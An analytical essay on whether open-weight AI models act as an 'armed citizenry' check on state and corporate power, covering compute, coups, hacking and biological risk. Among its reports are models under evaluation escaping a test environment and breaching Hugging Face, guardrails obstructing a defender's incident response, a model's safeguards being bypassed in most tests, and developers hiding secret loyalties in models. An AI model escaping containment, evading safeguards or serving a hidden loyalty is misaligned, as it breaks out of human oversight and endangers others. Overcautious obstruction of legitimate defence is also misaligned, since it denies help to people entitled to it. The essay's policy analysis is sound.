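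Madison counted men, and we can count compute in a similar way. Howard wrote in 2023 that the world had more computing capacity in gaming machines than in AI, and that gamers could pool theirs. Suppose 100 million gaming computers each do a twentieth of the work of an H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit. Together they would equal 5 million H100s. Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. A few American companies, chiefly Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, own most of that stock.

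$$\frac{100{,}000{,}000 \times \tfrac{1}{20}}{15{,}000{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{3}$$

Howard was probably right at the time. But by the end of 2025, the advantage of at least 17 to one that Madison gave citizens had become a disadvantage of three to one, and data centres have kept growing since. The estimate is rough, but its errors mostly overstate the citizens' power. It assumes that every gamer joins in, and it ignores how much more slowly data moves over home internet connections than through the cables inside a data centre.

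Most people who use a large open-weight model will therefore rent the hardware. They can switch between hosts, which makes them less dependent than they would be on a single developer, but each host can refuse them and a government can pressure all the hosts at once. By Harrington's reasoning about land and armies, these users are closer to tenants than to Alexander's yeoman, because they have the weights but don't own the hardware needed to run them.

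Alexander remarks in a footnote that people with open weights can use a model but cannot build on it as a frontier laboratory would. Small groups can fine-tune a model, which means training a finished model a little further. But Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that the upgrade from K3 to K3.1 Pro took much more computing than K3's own final stage of training.

### What a citizen could do with a model

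The fourth premise requires some way for a model on someone's computer to help restrain people in power. The most plausible way is scrutiny. A local reporter could use K3 to check ten years of council contracts, more pages than anyone at the paper has time to read. K3 can take in about a million tokens at once, perhaps 1,500 pages, so the reporter would feed it the contracts in batches. The model would list every payment, match the suppliers against company registers and flag firms that share an address with a councillor. The reporter would then check the matches by hand and publish. Because the model runs on the paper's own machine, no provider can refuse the job or hand leaked documents to the police. But the reporter still needs a law or a leaker to get the contracts, and voters or prosecutors who will act on the findings.

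An open-weight model could similarly help with legal defence. Someone facing eviction or a fine could use it to find the deadline, identify the relevant rule, and draft an appeal for a lawyer or legal-aid clinic to check. If many people did this, an agency that relied on nobody appealing would have to behave better, but none of this would help before a judge who takes orders from the government.

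Hotz's own example is propaganda. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he imagined an intelligence agency sending a thousand bots to persuade him of something, while an AI on his computer recognised the campaign and filtered it out like an advertisement. Such a filter would read his feed before he did, look for accounts that post in concert, check their claims and hide or label their posts. It would also inherit any slant its developer trained into it. The Stanford computer scientist James Landay warns in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that users of an open-weight model may not know what is in it. Owners can retrain a model they distrust, but they have to notice the slant first.

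A model adds least to secure communication, because encryption is what protects messages, and people had it long before language models. A local model can help a group set up encryption software, look for flaws in the code and translate messages without sending them to a company. It can't keep the network running if the government shuts it down, or stop an officer from demanding a password.

All four uses work by informing people or by making institutions work better. A language model does nothing directly against police at the door or soldiers in the street, and the police can carry off the computer. In the same interview, Hotz also conceded that he could find flaws in web browsers but could not deploy them slowly and steadily over five years, as an intelligence agency can. Downloading a model does not supply that kind of organisation, which Madison's militia got from its officers and state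 governments.

### Rulers who need fewer people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove an old restraint on rulers. People who seize power have always needed soldiers to obey them and officials to run the state, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems can fight and administer, a small group could do without those people. The head of a government or company might have the systems built to obey him personally. Developers might hide a secret loyalty in a model, which could pass it on if it helped build its successors. Or a few people might keep exclusive access to AI with unmatched capabilities in weapons design, strategy or hacking.

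Open weights help most against exclusive access to powerful models. If legislators, courts, opposition parties and newspapers can all run models close to the plotters' own, they have a better chance of spotting the plan or resisting a cyberattack. How much better depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones, and plotters inside a leading laboratory would be using a model that the public had never seen. Open weights also give outside researchers practice at finding hidden loyalties in released models, though not in the one that runs the army.

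Open weights do not give people back the power to withhold work the state needs. Giving every Roman plebeian or Swedish conscript a capable model would not have made the state need them more, and if the model could do their work, the state would have needed them less.

Open weights may even make it easier for a government to get around an AI company's refusal. Bove reports that the Department of Defense designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Whether or not a private company should have that veto, the government has less need for its consent if it can download a model nearly as good. Davidson and his co-authors favour rules against building AI with personal or secret loyalties, audits to enforce them, and sharing strong capabilities among several independent bodies. A public release of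 weights would at most supplement these institutional checks.

### Corporate power and the next model

The argument has better evidence when applied to companies, though its critics have a serious objection. In *Open (For Business)* (2023), David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued that releasing a model leaves the rest of the industry as concentrated as before. A few large firms still control the computing power, much of the data and the software frameworks that developers rely on. Openness can strengthen those firms, since outsiders improve their tools for free and lawmakers go easier on them.

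K3's launch partly supports them. Moonshot ran short of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscriptions within three days. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that releasing the weights would let Moonshot draw on hardware that other companies had already built. As the model spreads, the companies that own the hardware earn money from its use.

However, the objection has become weaker on price. In September 2026 Mozilla, which signed the July letter, put the best open model three points behind the leading closed model on a widely used index, at 60 per cent of the price. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume that had passed through OpenAI's developer service in late March. They add that leading laboratories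 could lose their margins if open models stay close enough at a fraction of the cost. Customers who can leave a provider are less exposed to its arbitrary decisions, even if they never download a model. Their ability to leave limits what a company can charge and how it treats them, but has little effect on its influence over a government.

Low prices make it unclear who will pay for the next model. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, argued in July 2026 that open weights discourage investment in frontier models. He predicted that a world dominated by open weights would end in "full AI communism", with the state supplying AI as public infrastructure. If he is right, the armed citizenry argument is self-defeating, because citizens would get their models from the state they hoped to restrain, much as the subjects of Machiavelli's new prince got their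 arms from him.

Stout replies that the state does not have to provide a good that everyone can use freely. Volunteers and companies supply Linux, the free operating system that underlies Android and much of cloud computing, and firms make money by selling related products and services. He adds that Ball cannot claim both that frontier models remain valuable and far better than free ones, and that the free ones will destroy the reason to invest in frontier models.

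Stout has the stronger argument so far, although Linux is an imperfect comparison. Thousands of people can improve an operating system a little at a time, but someone has to pay for a large training run all at once. Companies have been willing to do this, and Amazon released Ergo's weights on 1 December. They release open models to win users or to sell their cloud services and chips, and any of them can stop when that is no longer profitable.

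## Misuse, and whether defenders can keep up

The armed citizenry argument also depends on the claim that wide possession of powerful models protects more people than it endangers. Much of the public dispute about this has been over whether AI is more like a gun or a nuclear weapon.

### Gun or nuclear weapon

In *AI Is A Gun, Not A Nuke* (2023), Dylan Dean accepts that nuclear weapons are safest with a few rational holders, because both sides lose a nuclear exchange. But Dean argues that the best answer to a mass shooter is another armed person, so spreading guns widely protects people from criminals and from the state. Dean claims that intelligence works the same way, and compares an AI model to a defence lawyer, who evens the odds between an ordinary defendant and a prosecutor.

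The lawyer is a better comparison than the gun, but opposing lawyers in court argue the same case under the same rules and know who their opponent is. A hacker chooses the target and the time, and the victim may never learn who the hacker was and can't deter someone they can't identify.

Hotz and Fridman discussed the limits of such comparisons in an earlier episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *George Hotz* (2020). The defence wins in cryptography, but the attacker has the advantage with nuclear weapons, because it is much easier to build a warhead that splits into a hundred smaller ones than to shoot down all hundred. Owning a nuclear weapon therefore protects against someone else's only by threatening revenge.

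The philosopher Nick Bostrom took this worry further in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagined a world where nuclear bombs were easy to build from household materials. Among billions of people, a few would want to use one, and no police force could reliably stop them all in advance. He hypothesises that technological progress will eventually produce something this dangerous, and that civilisation will then probably be devastated unless it develops far stronger preventive policing and global governance. He discusses surveillance of everyone as one way to provide the policing. If he is right, the armed citizenry argument is seriously weakened, because preventing catastrophe would require the concentration of power that it opposes.

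In July 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave Dean's side its most prominent recent defence when he called for a "balance of power as the foundation of safety". Wroe (2026), in *Spreading AI widely is right. Spreading it recklessly is a gamble* (reprinted by Open Forum as *Balance of terror*), objected that nothing guarantees such a balance. Strategists spent careers trying to stabilise a nuclear standoff between two main players, and an AI standoff would have 8.3 billion. Even if a balance eventually emerged, a period of severe cyberattacks might come first. Wroe also noted that Zuckerberg exempted biological threats.

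The exemption doesn't refute Zuckerberg, since wide access could help defenders in one field and attackers in another. But it means no single comparison, with guns or with bombs, can show whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers overall.

### How the balance shifts

Researchers call the relative ease of attacking and defending the offence-defence balance. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked how it changes when both sides invest more. They write the attacker's expected success as a function \(F(A,D)\) of the attacker's investment \(A\) and the defender's investment \(D\). One measure of the balance is then

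$$R_{S^*}(D) = \frac{D}{\min\{A : F(A,D) = S^*\}}$$

which divides the defender's investment by the smallest investment that gives the attacker a chosen level of success, \(S^*\). If a defender spends $1 million and the attacker needs $3 million, the value is one third. A higher value means an easier attack.

The value of defensive spending can change as spending grows, even if both sides increase theirs equally. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a wall that covers half a border. It is nearly useless because attackers can go round it, so doubling its length much more than doubles its value. France's Maginot Line stopped short of the Belgian frontier partly because of cost, and Germany invaded through the gap.

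They found the same pattern in a model of cyberattacks, where more investment helps attackers at first and defenders later. A simplified version shows why. Suppose a program has 100 hidden flaws. Attackers and defenders search independently, each side finds a share \(p\) of them, and defenders fix every flaw they find. The attackers are left with

$$100 \times p \times (1-p)$$

usable flaws. If each side finds 10 per cent, that is 9 flaws. At 50 per cent it rises to 25, and at 90 per cent it falls back to 9. Better tools make the program less safe until both sides can find half the flaws, and safer after that.

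The later, safer stage requires defenders to act. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence. A hospital that never installs updates isn't protected when someone else fixes a flaw in its software.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model has one attacker and one defender, whereas a public release reaches a crowd. An invented example shows how much the size of the crowd matters:

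$$\text{successful attacks} = \text{attackers} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{share not stopped}$$

The chance of success here is each attacker's chance if nobody intervenes. Suppose there are ten attackers a year.

| Attackers | Chance of success | Share stopped | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 90% | 0.05 |
| 10 | 5% | 10% | 0.45 |
| 100 | 5% | 90% | 0.5 |
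| 100 | 5% | 99% | 0.05 |

The formula has no term for the number of honest users, so Hotz's point that good people outnumber bad ones matters only if the good ones raise the share of attacks stopped. If both groups grow tenfold and defenders still stop 90 per cent of attacks, ten times as many succeed, even though the ratio of good people to bad is unchanged. To get back to 0.05, defenders would have to stop 99 per cent.

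Defenders might be able to keep up with misuse. Two independent checks that each catch 90 per cent of attacks will together catch 99 per cent, and one volunteer's repair to a widely used program protects everybody who installs it. But if households guard only their own computers, having ten times as many of them do so doesn't protect the household next door. The size of the harm matters too. Society can live with one successful bank fraud every twenty years, but not with an engineered pandemic that often.

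### Hacking

Open-weight models have recently become much better at hacking. In July 2026 the British and American governments' testing bodies tested Moonshot's K3 on 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They measured how far it could turn each flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32 per cent, while GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model for hacking a month earlier, scored 24 per cent. K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, which the best closed models achieved for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

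The testers also had K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average. The simulation provided initial access and had no active defenders, so the result shows a danger to small, badly protected networks rather than to a well-run bank. The closed models ran without some safeguards that ordinary customers cannot turn off.

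*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that the alarm about open models might exceed the threat, citing K3's failure to run code. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai announced in August, soon weakened that argument. Z.ai released the model's weights about two weeks after the announcement. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that the model could build complete attacks on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests.

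These researchers work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, but others reached similar conclusions. The security firm Irregular saw GLM-5.3 complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In its own evaluation, published on 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute rated the model's ability to write attack code at more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

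Closed models have improved as well. On 2 December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest simulated network Britain's institute had built.

Actual misuse is harder to measure than capability. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that used an open-weight Qwen model to write its commands. The team tentatively linked the malware to Russian military intelligence. The malware reached the model through a hosting service, so the host could have cut it off. Later that year Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its closed Claude model against about thirty organisations. Anthropic noticed because the attackers were using its service. Nobody would have seen the same work on a private machine, so a short list of known attacks with open models is weak evidence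 that few have happened.

Defenders can use the same skills. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). But finding a flaw only protects people once someone repairs it, and many of the volunteers who maintain free software are already overworked.

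The US defence research agency DARPA therefore ran a contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, for systems that repair flaws as well as find them. In the August 2025 final, seven systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 a task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. The teams agreed to release their systems as open-source software. The contest is good evidence that sharing defensive tools works, but weaker evidence for open weights, because the systems relied heavily on closed models.

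A more direct test came in July 2026 at Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. OpenAI was evaluating the hacking ability of its closed models when they escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, so keeping the weights private had not contained them. Hugging Face first tried to defend itself with a model from a leading American lab, but the model's guardrails obstructed the response team, Fortune (2026) reported. The company used an open-weight model from Z.ai instead. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

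The incident strongly supports part of the armed citizenry argument. The victim needed a capable model immediately, a provider's rules hindered it, and an open-weight model worked instead. But Hugging Face employs experts who knew how to use that model. A small hospital with the same model would probably have been much less able to defend itself.

### Biology

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes the legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that publishing code helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws are hard to keep secret and knowing about them prompts programmers to fix them. Biology lacks this advantage, because nobody can send out an update that removes a weakness in the human immune system. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) adds that even a very capable protein model may not easily find cures for toxic agents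 designed with a weaker one.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this his main objection to the July letter on open weights. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly weaponise a pandemic-level virus with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years at best. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines. Regulators approved the first vaccines within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome, so much of the delay came from trials, manufacturing and distribution, which language models in millions of homes would do little to speed up.

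Amodei nevertheless opposes banning open-weight models. He calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good and argues that barring American businesses from using Chinese ones would do nothing about terrorists. He worries more about authoritarian governments building the most powerful AI, whether or not they publish the weights.

Scott Alexander is less worried about a sudden catastrophe. On Astral Codex Ten he notes that the median bioterrorist attack on Wikipedia's list killed nobody, and that agents such as anthrax and ricin do not scale. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He therefore thinks an early attack that kills only a couple of people would be enough to trigger the ban he predicts.

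He raises the best objection himself, which is that bioterrorism is so rare and AI is improving so fast that more dangerous models may arrive before anyone attempts an attack. He replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking would alarm the public anyway. The reply is plausible, but it relies on early attacks serving as a warning. Even then, a ban could stop only the next, more dangerous model, because people would already have downloaded the weights of earlier ones.

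How close that danger is depends on whether models help people who lack training. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. The evidence that they help novices carry out experiments is weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Of those with AI models, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but the differences were not statistically significant.

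The trial is reassuring about mid-2025 models, but so few people finished in either group that it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Newer models may also be better at teaching.

Open-weight models also refuse fewer requests. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), American testers at CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models they tested. They did not check whether the answers were accurate. They treated the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone who runs the weights on their own machine can remove its safeguards.

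### What a release adds

A model that explains something already in a library adds little danger. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues built on this point in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They proposed judging open models by marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what closed models, search engines and other existing tools allow. They said an assessor should first identify a specific threat, how bad it is without open models and how well current defences handle it, then measure what the model adds and how hard that is to defend against. They found that most studies had skipped some of these steps, and concluded that the evidence was too thin to establish the marginal risk of many kinds of misuse.

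OpenAI used a similar comparison before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how the company trained the larger model, with about 117 billion parameters, to be as dangerous as it could make it. The model practiced biological threat tasks with web access and hacking puzzles in a coding environment. It still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. It did slightly better in biology than existing open-weight models but did not substantially advance what they could do. This was a much better test than counting refusals because it measured what a determined attacker could do with the weights.

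Newer evidence has made the 2024 conclusion by Kapoor and his colleagues out of date for hacking. GLM-5.3 can build attacks that no public open-weight model could build at the time, and whoever has a copy can run it without a provider monitoring its use. The conclusion largely holds for biology, since the best laboratory trial found no clear benefit to novices.

Developers who assess marginal risk one release at a time can also miss how the danger accumulates. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last open one, each can pass the test while the total danger grows a great deal. A fairer baseline for a whole policy is the world in which developers had held back all of those models, although no single developer can bring that about.

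### Rules short of a ban

Amodei wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Such a rule could preserve most of the check on power that open weights offer, because the public would permanently keep any open-weight model that passed. It would also give defenders time. Fasano and colleagues report that selected defenders used Anthropic's closed Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before comparable models reached malicious users.

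Whoever runs the safety tests could misuse the power to block a release. A government might block a model because it dislikes what citizens could do with it, and the order that took Fable 5 offline in June showed how fast officials can act. Published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal to a court would reduce that danger. Testing would also have to cover Chinese models to be effective, as Amodei acknowledges, so it would need China's cooperation.

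Developers could instead release a model but withhold its most dangerous capabilities. Z.ai said it would reserve GLM-5.3's most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, Baptista and Chen reported, but Anthropic's tests suggest that this did little once the weights were public. Amodei points to research on modular training, which could let developers separate risky abilities from the rest of a model. How much citizens would lose depends on which ability is withheld. A reporter checking council contracts or a tenant drafting an appeal has no use for virology, but people need hacking skill to find spyware on their phones or respond to a computer break-in. Withholding that skill would leave governments and a few companies with the advantage.

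Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing text related to biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still lacked the dangerous knowledge after 10,000 steps of retraining on such text, with no apparent loss of other abilities, though they could use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. If the method works on models hundreds of times larger, it would reduce the most frightening risk while preserving nearly all of the check on power. It is much less promising for hacking, because a model that can repair programs can usually find ways to break them too.

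Regulating use lets people keep model weights and punishes those who misuse them. In theory, this preserves the most independence, but catching misuse on private machines before it does harm would require the kind of surveillance Bostrom describes. Governments can avoid much of that surveillance by regulating the outside goods and services people need to carry out a plan made on a computer. For example, a law requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders for dangerous sequences applies equally to customers who used an open model, a closed model or a textbook, and it doesn't require officials to inspect anyone's computer.
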